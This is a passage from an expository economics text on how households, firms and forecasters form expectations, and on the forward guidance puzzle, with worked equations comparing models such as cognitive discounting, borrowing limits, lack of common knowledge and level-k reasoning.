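Careless answers could also produce a negative β. If someone types 5 instead of 4, the revision is one point too high and the error one point too low. Bordalo and colleagues therefore compared errors at one horizon with revisions at another and still found overreaction. Their model does not explain why individuals underreacted to news about unemployment and short-term interest rates.

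### Which news, and for how long?

The inflation forecasts, which economists have studied most, are a borderline case. Broer and Kohlhas (2024), in *Forecaster (Mis-)Behavior*, also used the SPF and found a clearly negative individual β of −0.20, whereas Bordalo and colleagues found 0.18. Broer and Kohlhas looked one quarter further ahead and adjusted for some forecasters always being more optimistic than others. Without this adjustment, habitual optimists look as if they underreact, because they keep predicting too much and having to revise downwards.

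Broer and Kohlhas also found that forecasters gave too much weight to the average forecast from the previous survey and to recent inflation, but too little to changes in the exchange rate and unemployment. Diagnostic expectations would make them overreact to all of this news. Broer and Kohlhas suggest that forecasters are overconfident about how good their own information is and how much better it is than everyone else's. A forecaster who thinks that others know little has a reason to ignore their average forecast. But she also expects that average to barely move, so when it does move, she concludes that something large has happened. She may react too little or too much, depending on which effect is stronger.

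Frydman and Stillwagon (2021), in *Market Participants Neither Commit Predictable Errors nor Conform to REH*, object that all these regressions assume people never change how they forecast. They studied 24 SPF forecasters who each made more than 50 revisions to their inflation forecasts. Over the whole period, 14 of the 24 made no detectable systematic errors, and only 5 overreacted. Small samples explain part of this. When Bordalo and colleagues tested forecasters one at a time, for most variables only 20 to 30 per cent overreacted significantly. But only about 5 per cent underreacted significantly, and chance alone would not produce such a lopsided result.

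The instability is harder to answer. Frydman and Stillwagon used a method that lets the constant and β change at different dates, and found at least one change for all 24 forecasters. A more common test, which requires both to change together, detected changes for 13. Frydman and Stillwagon conclude that forecasters face changes in the economy that nobody can assign probabilities to in advance, and that they adapt their methods in response. Even the lower count makes it risky to put a fixed θ into a policy model. If forecasters change their methods when the economy changes, the Lucas critique applies to θ as well.

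### What households and firms expect

Coibion, Gorodnichenko and Kamdar (2018), in *The Formation of Expectations, Inflation, and the Phillips Curve*, review surveys in which people other than professional forecasters disagree widely even about the past. Swedish households disagreed about recent inflation almost as much as about future inflation, and their beliefs about past inflation strongly predicted their forecasts. Results were similar for households and firm managers in New Zealand. These people lack full information, whether or not they use the information they have rationally.

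Much of what people know about the economy comes from their own lives. In 1977, Swedish women thought inflation was higher than Swedish men did, probably because women bought more of the food and food prices had risen faster than other prices. Ulrike Malmendier and Stefan Nagel found that Americans give extra weight to the inflation they have lived through. Using surveys from around the world, D'Acunto and Weber (2026), in *Information and Macroeconomic Expectations*, find that distrust also helps to explain why people rely on local sources and learn little from national figures.

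Some people have no forecast until a researcher asks for one. In *Do People Have Economic Expectations?*, Andre, Chopra and colleagues (2026) asked about 3,000 US households for their expectations, then asked whether they had held even a rough one before the survey. For inflation, 60 per cent said they had. For the federal funds rate, the interest rate the US central bank steers, only 30 per cent said so. This is a difficulty for forward guidance, which works through beliefs about future interest rates. Among German firm managers, 81 per cent already had an expectation about inflation.

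People who make up a forecast on the spot are easy to influence. In one experiment by Andre and colleagues, British respondents read a short explanation of investment returns that used either 2 or 20 per cent as its example. Among respondents with no previous expectation, those who read the higher number expected returns 4.9 percentage points higher than those who read the lower one. Among respondents who already had an expectation, the difference was 2.6 points. In *The Psychology of Macroeconomic Expectations*, Bordalo, Gennaioli and colleagues (2026) asked Dutch respondents to recall a personal financial or health problem before answering questions about inflation and house prices. This changed their forecasts, even though a past illness gives no information about prices. Bordalo and colleagues think that the memory brings similar experiences to mind, and that people use these to imagine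 the economy's future.

Researchers have also studied whether the forecasts people give in surveys affect what they do. People who expect high inflation may differ from others in many ways, so comparing the two groups' spending proves little. Researchers therefore give a randomly chosen group some information, such as an official forecast, and compare its later beliefs and choices with those of a group that received none. *Expectations Matter* (Coibion and Gorodnichenko, 2026) draws on more than a decade of such trials.

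When Andre and colleagues showed US households an expert inflation forecast, the average expectation fell by 3.1 percentage points. The fall was 0.8 points larger among people who had no previous expectation, but more of it had faded two or three days later than among other people. Measuring beliefs only on the first day would therefore overstate how much these people had learned. In a separate experiment on investing, expected stock returns also predicted choices less well among people who had only just formed their forecast.

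The same information can also mean different things to different people. *Narratives about the Macroeconomy* (Andre, Haaland and colleagues, 2026) asked more than 10,000 US households and 100 academic experts to explain the recent surge in inflation. Households paid more attention to supply than to demand and often blamed politics. In further experiments, the explanation people had in mind affected both their inflation forecasts and how they interpreted new information. A regression with a single measure of rigidity can't easily capture these effects, because it treats news as a number that people either receive or miss.

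### The inflation that did not fall

Household expectations may help to explain a well-known failure of the standard model. In a Phillips curve with expectations,

inflation = expected inflation − κ × (unemployment − its normal rate)

where κ measures how strongly unemployment holds prices back. Suppose κ is 0.3 and unemployment is 4 points above normal, as it might be in a deep recession. If firms expect 2 per cent inflation, actual inflation should be 2 − 1.2, or 0.8 per cent, and if low inflation then lowers expectations, it should keep falling. After the 2008 financial crisis, US unemployment rose sharply, but inflation did not show a persistent decline. Economists called this the missing disinflation, and some declared the Phillips curve dead.

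Coibion and Gorodnichenko (2013), in *Is The Phillips Curve Alive and Well After All?*, pointed out that households' inflation expectations rose between 2009 and 2011, and attributed the rise to higher oil prices. If firms thought as households did and expected, say, 3.2 per cent, the Phillips curve gives inflation of 2 per cent. The curve would then have worked as usual, and economists' mistake would have been to use the expectations of professional forecasters or rational agents.

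The weak point is the assumption that firms think like households. Coibion and Gorodnichenko had statistical and survey evidence for it, and the New Zealand findings support it, since managers there disagreed with each other about past inflation as much as households did. But a far larger share of German managers than of US households had thought about inflation before being surveyed, which is a reason for caution.

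Coibion and Gorodnichenko (2025), in *Inflation, Expectations and Monetary Policy*, argue that most people's inflation expectations are not anchored to the central bank's target. These expectations, as measured in surveys, can explain much of the surge in inflation after 2020 and its later fall when combined with supply shocks. They doubt that a new policy framework would anchor expectations, partly because many people stop following inflation when it is low.

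Using measured expectations instead of assumed ones improves explanations of the past, but it helps a central bank less when it is considering a new policy. The bank can ask people what they expect under the current policy, but it still needs a theory of how they form their forecasts to predict what they would expect under a different one.

### Forecasting in the laboratory

Laboratory experimenters can know for certain what the rational forecast would have been, which survey researchers cannot, because they choose the equation that turns forecasts into prices. *Behavioral and Experimental Macroeconomics and Policy Analysis* (Hommes, 2021) reviews experiments in which participants repeatedly forecast a price and earn more the closer they get. Participants see past prices but do not know the equation.

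In one experiment, six participants faced one of these two markets:

price = 60 − (20/21) × (average forecast − 60) + chance

price = 60 + (20/21) × (average forecast − 60) + chance

The rational forecast is 60 in both markets. The market with the minus sign works like Muth's crop market, where a high expected price leads to a low actual one. The market with the plus sign works more like a stock market, where people who expect higher prices buy and push the price up. The price soon settled at 60 in the first market, while participants in the second quickly agreed on a price other than 60.

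People in the stock-like market did not correct themselves because their errors were small. If everyone forecasts 70, the price in the crop-like market is about 50.5, and people can see from an error of 19.5 points that they need a new method. In the stock-like market the price is about 69.5, so everyone is off by only half a point. Muth had argued that individual mistakes do little harm so long as they are not strongly correlated, but the way the price forms in the stock-like market makes them correlated.

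The mistakes can become very large. In another experiment, participants forecast the price of an asset worth 60, a value they could have calculated from the average dividend and interest rate they were given. In one group the price rose above 900 before it hit a ceiling of 1,000 and crashed. Later experiments produced bubbles in groups of up to 100 people. When the experimenters added computer traders that always bet on a return to 60, prices stayed much closer to 60, though in some groups they kept swinging around it.

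Mikhail Anufriev and Cars Hommes could reproduce these patterns with four simple rules, by assuming that people drift towards whichever rule has recently worked best. One is a form of adaptive expectations:

forecast = 0.65 × last price + 0.35 × last forecast

Another follows the trend:

forecast = last price + 1.3 × last change in price

After a price rises from 60 to 70, a trend-follower expects 83. This rule does badly in the crop-like market, and people abandon it. It does well in the stock-like market as long as enough others use it, because their forecasts keep the trend going. So the same people could look almost rational in the crop-like market and reckless in the stock-like one.

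Something similar may have happened among US households when Paul Volcker, who became head of the central bank in 1979, set out to bring down inflation. Over the next two years, household forecasts split into two clusters, one still near the old high rate and one well below it. Hommes interprets the higher cluster as people who expected inflation to stay where it was and the lower one as people who believed Volcker. Sticky information could also produce two clusters if some households had heard about the new policy and others had not. William Branch compared the two explanations using the University of Michigan's household survey and found that a model in which people switch between forecasting rules fitted better than one in which a fixed share of people update their information each period.

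## Why did promises about future interest rates move the economy less than models predicted?

In December 2008 the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, cut its interest rate almost to zero and reached the zero lower bound, where it could not usefully cut further. It then relied partly on forward guidance, or announcements about the future path of the rate. At first it said only that the rate would stay low "for some time". In August 2011 it gave a date, mid-2013, which it later moved to late 2014 and then to mid-2015. If households follow the Euler equation, a credible promise to keep rates low should raise spending at once. But in the models that central banks were using, it raised spending much more than seemed believable. Economists call this the forward guidance puzzle, though some deny that the puzzle exists.

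### How a distant promise works in the standard model

Let x be the output gap in per cent, and let r be the real interest rate (the interest rate minus expected inflation), measured in percentage points per quarter above or below its normal level. If households consume everything the economy produces, the Euler equation becomes approximately

x(now) = E[x(next quarter)] − σ × r(now)

where σ is the sensitivity of spending to the interest rate. The same equation will hold next quarter and in every quarter after that, so we can replace each future x in turn:

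x(now) = −σ × E[r(now) + r(next quarter) + r(the quarter after) + …]

In the standard model, every future real interest rate has the same weight in determining output today. Suppose the central bank promises to lower the real rate by one point for a single quarter, 20 quarters from now, and to keep it at its normal level in all other quarters. If σ, the sensitivity of output to the real rate, is 0.2, as in Gabaix's *A Behavioral New Keynesian Model* (2020), output rises by 0.2 per cent today, as much as if the cut took place today. It stays 0.2 per cent higher through the quarter of the cut, so the total gain in output is 21 times the gain from an immediate one-quarter cut.

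This happens because households want to spend the same amount each quarter when the interest rate is normal. The low rate in quarter 20 makes them spend more in that quarter than in quarter 21, when everything is back to normal. The rate is also normal before quarter 20, so they want to spend as much in each earlier quarter as they will in quarter 20. A household acting alone would respond slightly less to a distant cut than to an immediate one. But when all households spend more, they raise each other's incomes, which makes up the difference. The result therefore depends on each household expecting all the others to plan the same way.

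Prices make the effect larger. In the standard model, firms that set a price know they may be stuck with it for a while, so inflation depends on what they expect later:

inflation(now) = β × E[inflation(next quarter)] + κ × x(now)

With Gabaix's values of β = 0.99 and κ = 0.11, a promise to cut the rate 20 quarters from now raises inflation today about 19 times as much as an immediate cut does, because it raises output in so many quarters. This assumes the central bank holds the real rate at its normal level in the meantime. If it holds the nominal rate fixed instead, higher expected inflation lowers the real rate, which raises spending and inflation further. The same promise then raises output today by almost 2 per cent, ten times the effect of an immediate cut.

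### What the Federal Reserve's announcements did

The effect of a promise of low rates is hard to measure because the public may take it as a sign that the central bank is worried about the economy. Economists call guidance Delphic if it mainly reveals the bank's forecast, and Odyssean if it commits the bank to a looser policy than usual. Delphic guidance can make people gloomier even as it lowers the interest rates they expect.

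In *The Forward Guidance Puzzle* (2012, later revised), Del Negro, Giannoni and Patterson measured how each forecaster in the monthly Blue Chip survey changed their predictions around Federal Reserve announcements. They removed the part of each change that other economic news and movements in asset prices could explain. After the August 2011 announcement, forecasters lowered their estimate of current growth by about 0.6 percentage points, though this figure is imprecise. They barely reacted in January 2012, and in September 2012 they raised their growth forecasts by about one percentage point. The August statement had described growth as slow, whereas in September the Federal Reserve promised to keep policy loose even after the recovery strengthened, and also announced new bond purchases.

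Del Negro and colleagues compared many Federal Reserve statements to estimate separate effects for dated guidance, bond purchases and the wording about the economy. Dated guidance lowered the short-term rate that forecasters expected a year later by about 0.15 percentage points and raised their forecasts of growth and inflation by about 0.3 points each.

Del Negro, Giannoni and Patterson then simulated a similar promise in a model developed at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York. In the simulation, the central bank promised to keep its rate at 0.25 per cent until mid-2015, which lowered the expected rate at the end of 2014 by 0.15 percentage points. Growth jumped to an annual rate of almost 9 per cent in the next quarter, and the growth forecast for 2013 as a whole rose from 2.2 to 4.9 per cent. In the published version of the paper (2023), they conclude that the actual effects on output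 and inflation expectations were 28 and 8 times smaller than standard models implied.

The gap is large, but both the estimated and the simulated effects are uncertain. The estimates rest on three dated announcements and assume that the effects of guidance, bond purchases and wording add up. In the simulation, the promise lowered interest rates five to ten years ahead much more than it did in 2014, which made the boom larger. Campbell, Fisher and colleagues (2016) found that guidance did harm in the first years after the crisis, compared with following a policy rule, but seems to have helped from late 2011. They say the puzzle does not affect their results.

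Bundick and Smith (2020), in *Should We Be Puzzled by Forward Guidance?*, question whether the gap exists. They used movements in interest-rate futures on the days of Federal Reserve meetings to isolate the part of each announcement that surprised investors, then traced what happened to output. A surprise that lowered the rate expected a year ahead by 0.04 percentage points raised output by about 0.15 per cent at its peak, or 3.8 per cent for each full percentage point, with a 90 per cent interval of 1.25 to 10.19. Three well-known models of ordinary interest-rate changes imply between 3 and 5 per cent, although two of those estimates are very imprecise.

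Bundick and Smith then fitted a standard model, with no extra discounting of the future, to the same data, and it gave 3.3 per cent. Because they chose the parameters to match the measured responses, this is weaker evidence than a successful prediction, but most of the values they needed were ordinary. They estimate that a fall of 0.15 points in the expected rate would raise output by about 0.6 per cent, which is not far from the 0.3 points of growth that Del Negro and colleagues found. The two teams therefore disagree less about the data than about what a standard model implies. Bundick and Smith defend the model only for guidance about the next one to three years. In their model, too, a cut in the real rate has a larger effect the further away it is.

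### A central bank that ignores a boom

Eggertsson and Schüle (2024), in *The Forward Guidance Puzzle Is Not a Puzzle*, attribute the gap to how the promises are simulated. In the usual experiment, the central bank promises to cut its rate in the future and not to raise it before then, however high output and inflation climb. Central banks normally follow something closer to a Taylor rule, which raises the interest rate when inflation or output is above target.

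They show the difference in a simplified model where inflation is just κ times the output gap. If the bank fixes its nominal rate until it makes a cut of size Δ in T quarters, output today rises by

σΔ × (1 + κσ)^T

which grows with T. If the bank follows a Taylor rule until then, with responses φ to inflation and ψ to output, output rises by

σΔ/(1 + σ(φκ + ψ)) × [(1 + κσ)/(1 + σ(φκ + ψ))]^T

With their values of σ = 1.989, κ = 0.0029, φ = 1.5 and ψ = 0.125, the expression in square brackets is 0.80. A promise to cut rates 20 quarters ahead therefore has about 1 per cent of the effect of an immediate cut, even though everyone in the model is fully rational. People know that the bank would raise rates if a boom began early, so the boom never develops.

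This answer also applies at the zero lower bound, because a central bank at zero can still raise its rate. Eggertsson and Schüle simulate a six-quarter slump in which the bank promises to keep its rate at zero for four extra quarters. If it keeps the rate at zero throughout the slump, the output gap jumps by 7 per cent and inflation by 3 per cent. If it follows a Taylor rule during the slump, the output gap stays near zero and inflation rises about half as much.

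Eggertsson and Schüle looked for cases in which the authorities really did want a boom, and found four in the 1930s. President Franklin Roosevelt took office in 1933 promising to bring prices back to their 1926 level. The appointment of Marriner Eccles to lead the Federal Reserve in 1934 made that promise more credible. The government retreated from the promise in 1937 and renewed it in 1938. For each episode, Eggertsson and Schüle calculated how many extra months of zero interest rates the model needed to match the change in output, and compared this with what two-year bond yields implied.

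| Episode | Change in expected months at zero, from bond yields | Change the model needs to match output |
|---|---|---|
| Roosevelt takes office, 1933 | +4 | +6 |
| Eccles appointed, 1934 | +9 | +10 |
| Retreat, 1937 | −8 | −8 |
| Promise renewed, 1938 | +6 | +5 |

The match is close, and the changes in output were large, with a fall of 18 per cent after the retreat of 1937 and a rise of 11 per cent after the reversal. But Roosevelt also left the gold standard, increased government spending and encouraged firms to raise prices, so interest-rate expectations were not the only thing that changed. Eggertsson and Schüle also chose some of the model's parameters to fit the collapse of 1929 to 1933. Their evidence makes it plausible that a promise to tolerate a boom can be very powerful, but it doesn't show how people respond to the more modest promises that central banks usually make.

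### Cognitive discounting

Gabaix keeps the standard model's households and firms but changes how they see the future. Let X be a list of everything that moves the economy away from normal, including announced changes in policy. In reality X evolves as

X(next quarter) = Γ × X(now) + chance

where Γ describes how disturbances persist and affect each other. People believe instead that

X(next quarter) = m × [Γ × X(now) + chance]

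where m is between 0 and 1. They shrink every expected deviation from normal a little. To look two quarters ahead they apply the same belief twice, and so shrink it twice. After k quarters,

believed deviation = m^k × rationally expected deviation

Under cognitive discounting, people underestimate future departures from normal, and do so more the further ahead those departures are. Suppose the real interest rate is normally 2 per cent a year, and the central bank announces that it will be 1 per cent in four quarters' time. If people multiply the announced change by a factor m of 0.85 for each quarter ahead, they expect a fall of 0.85⁴ = 0.52 points, to 1.48 per cent. If the bank announces the same rate for 20 quarters ahead, they expect 1.96 per cent. They still give full weight to the normal interest rate and their normal income when they plan, so they are not impatient in the way that a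 present-biased person is.

Households still follow an Euler equation, but one based on their own beliefs. Each expects its spending next quarter to differ from normal by only m times as much as it really will. The equation for the whole economy is therefore

x(now) = M × E[x(next quarter)] − σ × r(now)

where E is again the rational expectation and M equals m in the basic model. Replacing future values of x as before gives

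x(now) = −σ × E[r(now) + M × r(next quarter) + M² × r(the quarter after) + …]

With M = 0.85 and σ = 0.2, an immediate cut of one point still raises output by 0.2 per cent. A cut promised for four quarters ahead raises output today by 0.10 per cent. A cut promised for 20 quarters ahead raises it by less than 0.01 per cent, about 4 per cent of the effect with rational agents.

Gabaix chose 0.85 cautiously. Jeffrey Fuhrer and Glenn Rudebusch had estimated an equation of this form in 2004 and found a value of about 0.65, with a standard error of 0.15, but Gabaix considered that estimate extreme. M is hard to estimate separately from other parameters, such as the size of economic shocks, so these figures are only rough guides. Gabaix derives cognitive discounting from noisy signals about the economy, so m may not be constant. A central bank that explained its plans better might raise m.

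The fix works only if inattention compounds with the horizon. Andre and colleagues found that most US households have no expectation of the federal funds rate until someone asks. If those households simply ignored interest rates, promises at every horizon and ordinary cuts would all have much smaller effects, but a cut promised for 20 quarters ahead would still have as much effect as a cut today. Gabaix includes this kind of inattention in an extended model, where the perceived change in the interest rate is the true change multiplied by a fixed fraction and by m^k. Only the m^k term makes distant promises weaker than near ones.

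### When prices respond as well

Gabaix's firms discount the future too. The full model has two equations:

x(now) = M × E[x(next quarter)] − σ × (i − E[inflation(next quarter)] − rⁿ)

inflation(now) = β × M_f × E[inflation(next quarter)] + κ × x(now)

Here i is the nominal interest rate, and rⁿ is the natural rate, the real interest rate that would keep output at its normal level. M_f, which Gabaix sets at 0.80, is the firms' version of M and also depends on how long prices stay fixed. When M and M_f are both 1, this is the standard model.

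Suppose the bank never changes its nominal rate. In the standard model, the economy can then follow many different paths. If people expect inflation, the real rate falls, they spend more, and the inflation they expected arrives. The usual remedy is the Taylor principle: the bank must raise its rate by more than one point for each extra point of inflation. In Gabaix's model there is only one stable path, even with a fixed nominal rate, if

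(1 − βM_f) × (1 − M)/(κσ) > 1

Under the calibration, the left side is (1 − 0.792) × 0.15/(0.11 × 0.2), or about 1.4. In the standard model it is zero, because M is 1.

Suppose people expect inflation to be one point higher in every future quarter, though nothing else in the economy has changed. With a fixed nominal rate, the real rate is one point lower, and output settles at 0.2/0.15, or 1.33 per cent above normal. That extra output raises inflation by 0.11 × 1.33/0.208, or 0.7 points, which is 1 divided by the ratio of 1.4. Because this is less than the one point people expected, the expectation cannot be self-fulfilling. If the ratio were below 1, the boom would raise inflation by more than people had expected, and some smaller boom that gradually faded could be self-fulfilling.

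The same ratio determines whether a promise has less effect the further ahead it applies, when the bank fixes its nominal rate in the meantime. The table uses Gabaix's parameter values to show the percentage rise in today's output after a promise to cut the rate by one percentage point for one quarter.

| Quarters until the cut | Rational, real rate otherwise fixed | Gabaix, real rate otherwise fixed | Rational, nominal rate fixed until the cut | Gabaix, nominal rate fixed until the cut |
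|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| 4 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.25 | 0.13 |
| 8 | 0.20 | 0.05 | 0.38 | 0.10 |
| 20 | 0.20 | 0.01 | 1.96 | 0.07 |

When the nominal rate is fixed, the effect of a promised rate cut in Gabaix's model still fades the further ahead the cut is, but much more slowly. A promise to cut rates in 20 quarters has a third of the effect of an immediate cut, because rising inflation partly offsets people's short-sightedness.

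Ji (2022), in *Can Discounting Alone Resolve the Forward Guidance Puzzle?*, shows that even this depends on Gabaix's other parameters. Gabaix made spending unusually insensitive to interest rates (σ = 0.2) and prices unusually slow to change (κ = 0.11). Ji replaced these with values from a standard textbook (σ = 0.99 and κ = 0.17) and left M at 0.85. When the bank fixed its nominal rate, promises again became more powerful the further away they were. In Gabaix's equations with these values, an immediate cut of one point raises output by 1 per cent, and a cut promised for 12 quarters ahead raises it by almost 13 per cent.

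Gabaix's condition explains the failure, since it requires a ratio above 1 and the textbook values reduce that ratio from 1.4 to 0.2. Ji found that the puzzle survived even when M was 0.65, which gives a ratio of 0.9. Gabaix missed the problem in his forward guidance experiment because he held the real rate fixed, which rules out feedback from inflation. When Ji did the same, the effect of a distant promise faded under both sets of parameters.

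Ji's remedy is to make wages slow to change as well. In the basic model, wages rise faster than prices in a boom, which raises firms' costs and adds to inflation. If wages are at least as sticky as prices, which Ji considers realistic, an M of 0.85 is enough to remove the puzzle even with textbook values for the other parameters. Cognitive discounting can therefore remove the puzzle only if inflation responds weakly enough to a boom. Gabaix's original calibration is also sensitive to small changes in m. Raising m alone from 0.85 to 0.88 would bring the ratio just below 1. Ji reports that regressions on survey forecasts imply values of m between 0.73 and 0.92.

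### What changes for policy

The zero lower bound is much less dangerous in Gabaix's model than in the standard one. If the natural rate falls to −1 per cent a quarter and the central bank can't lower its rate below zero, the real rate is too high for as long as the slump lasts. People then expect lower output and inflation, and falling inflation raises the real rate further. In the standard model with Gabaix's parameters, output falls by 13 per cent at once if people expect the slump to last five years. If they expect it to last ten years, the equations give an impossible fall of more than 200 per cent. With cognitive discounting, the falls are about 2 and 3 per cent. Output never falls by more than about 4.5 per cent, however long the slump lasts, provided that the ratio is above 1. Gabaix compares this with Japan, which spent many years with interest rates near zero and had a mild slump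 but no collapse.

Discounting also weakens the case for price-level targeting. Suppose an increase in oil prices pushes up inflation. Under price-level targeting, the central bank promises to bring prices back to their original path, which requires inflation below its usual rate later. In the standard model this is the best policy for a bank that can commit itself. Firms that expect lower prices later raise their own prices less now, so the bank can control inflation with a smaller loss of output. Firms that discount the future respond less to the promise, but the bank must still cause the later deflation to keep it. In Gabaix's model the best policy therefore leaves prices permanently higher, by

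(weight on output/κ) × (1 − M_f) × total output lost

where the weight says how much the bank cares about output relative to inflation. Gabaix sets it at 0.02. If the quarterly output gaps during the episode add up to −10 per cent, prices should end up 0.02/0.11 × 0.2 × 10, or about 0.4 per cent, above their original path. If firms were rational, M_f would be 1 and prices would return all the way. The household parameter M makes no difference to this result, although it affects the interest rates the bank needs to carry out the policy.

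Finally, government transfers affect spending, because households notice the cheque but underestimate the later taxes that pay for it. The equation for output gains an extra term, b × deficit, where b is zero for rational households. Gabaix shows that when the natural rate is negative and the interest rate is stuck at zero, large enough deficit-funded transfers would restore both output and inflation to their ideal levels, which no policy can do in the standard model.

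However, the deficit would have to be enormous. With Gabaix's parameters, b is about 0.0016, so a transfer of $1,000 directly raises output by $1.60. To offset a natural rate of −1 per cent a quarter, the government would have to transfer more than the economy's entire output every quarter. The household in this model underestimates future taxes, but it still spreads a windfall over an endless life and takes most of the benefit as extra leisure. The 2008 tax rebates suggest that actual households spend far more than this within three months. Cognitive discounting can explain people's weak response to distant interest rates, but in this basic form it does not explain their strong response to transfers.

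## Can different assumptions about agents explain the same weak response?

Cognitive discounting is one of several assumptions that can produce a weak response to forward guidance. Households that are short of cash spend much of a transfer, and the same shortage may keep them from acting on an interest rate five years away. Other economists assume that people understand the announcement but doubt that others have heard it, or that people think through only its first few consequences. These assumptions differ in what else they imply.

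### Households that may run out of cash

A household that wants to take advantage of a future rate cut must spend more now and run down its savings. McKay, Nakamura and Steinsson (2015), in *The Power of Forward Guidance Revisited*, give two reasons why it might hold back. If it may hit a borrowing limit before the cut arrives, it has less reason to plan beyond that point. It also needs its savings in case its income falls, because it can't insure against that. The further away the cut is, the more savings it would have to use up, and the more reluctant it is to spend.

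Everyone in McKay and colleagues' model has rational expectations, but an interest-rate cut promised for five years ahead has only about 40 per cent of the effect it has in the standard model. A cut promised for ten years ahead has almost no effect on output today. They also simulated a slump that keeps the economy at the zero lower bound for five years and initially lowers output by 4 per cent. In the standard model, the central bank can prevent this fall by promising to keep its rate at zero for a little more than three extra quarters, but in their model the same promise still leaves a significant recession.

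The result depends on who gets the extra income in a boom. Iván Werning showed in 2015 that borrowing limits need not weaken forward guidance. If everyone's income, assets and borrowing limits rise in proportion to total income, households near their limits respond less to the interest rate but more to income, and the two differences can cancel out. If incomes also become safer in a boom, people need fewer savings, and forward guidance is even stronger than in the standard model. McKay and colleagues get a weak response partly because the extra income in their model goes mainly to people with high incomes. But Pfäuti and Seyrich (2022) report evidence in *A Behavioral Heterogeneous Agent New Keynesian Model* that monetary policy moves incomes most among households with a high MPC, so income risk alone is a doubtful explanation for the weak response.

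### Short lives and short plans

People may also care less about distant interest rates because they might die first. Del Negro and colleagues used finite lives in one answer to the puzzle, but Gabaix objects that people live too long for this to matter much. If adults have 40 years left on average, their chance of dying each quarter is 1 in 160. Even if this lowered M, the weight on next quarter's output, by the full 1/160, M would be 0.994. An interest rate cut promised for 20 quarters ahead would keep 88 per cent of its effect.

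Michael Woodford proposed in 2019 that people work out the consequences of a policy only up to some horizon, which may be much shorter than their lifetimes. Suppose 85 per cent of people look at least one quarter ahead, 85 per cent of those look at least two quarters ahead, and so on. Then 52 per cent look at least four quarters ahead, and 4 per cent look at least 20 quarters ahead. If each person responds fully to promises within their horizon and ignores the rest, the total response is the same as if everyone applied cognitive discounting with m = 0.85.

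### Doubts about what others know

In the standard model, a distant promise has its full effect only if households expect each other to respond to it. This requires common knowledge, meaning that everyone has heard the promise, knows that everyone else has heard it, knows that everyone else knows this, and so on. *Forward Guidance without Common Knowledge* (Angeletos and Lian, 2018) drops this assumption but keeps rational expectations.

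Suppose the central bank promises a cut of one percentage point and everyone hears it, but each person thinks only three-quarters of the others did. Each person expects a cut of 1 point, thinks others expect 0.75 on average, and thinks others believe the average expectation is 0.56. Each further level of beliefs about beliefs is a quarter smaller, so the twentieth moves by only 0.004 points. The higher levels matter more for distant promises, because spending now depends on expected income next quarter, and that income depends on what other people will then expect about the quarter after. People in the model don't have to work through these levels, as long as they correctly forecast how much others will spend.

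In one version of the model, the lack of common knowledge looks just like extra discounting. Let γ be the weight that people's plans for their own future spending have in their decisions today, and α the weight of what they expect others to spend. With common knowledge, a promise affects output through

output now = (γ + α) × E[output next quarter]

Without common knowledge, this becomes

output now = (γ + qα) × E[output next quarter]

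except in the last quarter before the cut. Here q, which is between 0 and 1, measures how much common knowledge there is. It is 0.75 in the example.

Households in the standard model spend only about 1 per cent of extra income within a quarter, so α is about 0.01 and γ about 0.99. With q = 0.75, the sum falls from 1 to 0.9975, and a promise for 20 quarters ahead loses only about 5 per cent of its effect. The doubts matter much more when prices can change and the bank holds its nominal rate fixed, because they weaken every round of the feedback between inflation and spending. With textbook parameters, Angeletos and Lian find that a 25 per cent doubt reduces the effect of a five-year promise by about 90 per cent. Most of this reduction must come from the link between spending and inflation, so the doubts explain little of the weak response in an economy where prices hardly respond.

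### A few steps of reasoning

With level-k reasoning, people know the central bank's promise but think through its consequences for only k steps. García-Schmidt and Woodford (2019), in *Are Low Interest Rates Deflationary?*, use a gradual version they call reflective equilibrium. They find that a promise to keep rates low for a long time raises output and inflation, but by less than some perfect-foresight analyses imply.

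Farhi and Werning (2019), in *Monetary Policy, Bounded Rationality, and Incomplete Markets*, assume that people reason in a whole number of steps. Level-1 people know the new path of interest rates but expect incomes to stay as they were. Level-2 people expect everyone else to behave like level-1 people, level-3 people expect everyone else to behave like level-2 people, and so on. As the number of steps grows, people's behaviour approaches what it would be under rational expectations.

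Their simplest model with borrowing limits has fixed prices. Suppose the interest rate is 2 per cent a year and each household has a 15 per cent chance a year of hitting its limit. A household cannot borrow against income that arrives after it hits the limit, so it discounts future income at 2 + 15 = 17 per cent a year. It also spends extra wealth at that rate. The central bank now announces a brief rate cut in four years' time, large enough to raise output by 1 per cent today if everyone were rational.

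- Step 1: households expect no change in their incomes. They discount the effect of the cut over four years and raise spending by e^(−0.17 × 4), or 0.51 per cent.
- Step 2: households realise that others will also spend more, which will raise incomes until the cut. The rise in income gets larger as the cut approaches, but households also discount later income more, so the extra income at every date is worth the same 0.51 per cent today. Four years of it are worth about 2 per cent of a year's income. Households spend this at 17 per cent a year, which adds 0.34 per cent and brings the total to 0.85.
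- Step 3: households also take into account the income that comes from the extra spending in step 2. This adds 0.12 per cent, for a total of 0.97.

Each step adds another part of the general-equilibrium effect, and the total approaches 1. The table compares these households with ones that never hit a borrowing limit and so discount at only 2 per cent.

| Steps of reasoning | Rise in output today, no borrowing limits (%) | Rise in output today, 15% chance a year of hitting the limit (%) |
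|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.92 | 0.51 |
| 2 | 1.00 | 0.85 |
| 3 | 1.00 | 0.97 |
| Unlimited (rational) | 1.00 | 1.00 |

For rational households, borrowing limits make no difference here because Werning's two effects cancel. For households without borrowing limits, stopping after one step of reasoning lowers the response by only 8 per cent. Together, the two assumptions cut it by about half. Borrowing limits shrink the direct effect of the promise, and one-step households ignore the rise in future income that would otherwise make up for this. Farhi and Werning get a similar figure from a fuller model in which households also save against income risk and about 15 per cent of them are at their limit. When they let prices change, the two assumptions still reduce the response much more together than separately.

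The explanation works only if people reason very little. With two steps of reasoning, the four-year promise has 85 per cent of its full effect in the simple model, and responses in the fuller model are also close to rational from two steps on. Farhi and Werning defend a low k with laboratory experiments in which most people take no more than three steps, but the games in those experiments are much simpler than an economy. Even two or three steps would leave little of their result for a four-year promise. More of the result would remain for more distant promises. In the simple model, a ten-year promise has 18 per cent of its full effect after one step and 49 per cent after two.

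### Why aggregate data cannot tell them apart

Two models are observationally equivalent if they imply the same pattern in the data at hand. Gabaix gives an example in which even M cannot be estimated from the output gap. Suppose prices are fixed and the central bank always keeps its rate at the natural rate. Then

x(now) = M × E[x(next quarter)] + η(now)

where x is the output gap and η is a demand shock that economists cannot observe. Each quarter, η equals ρ times its previous value plus a new random part. The solution is

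x(now) = η(now)/(1 − Mρ)

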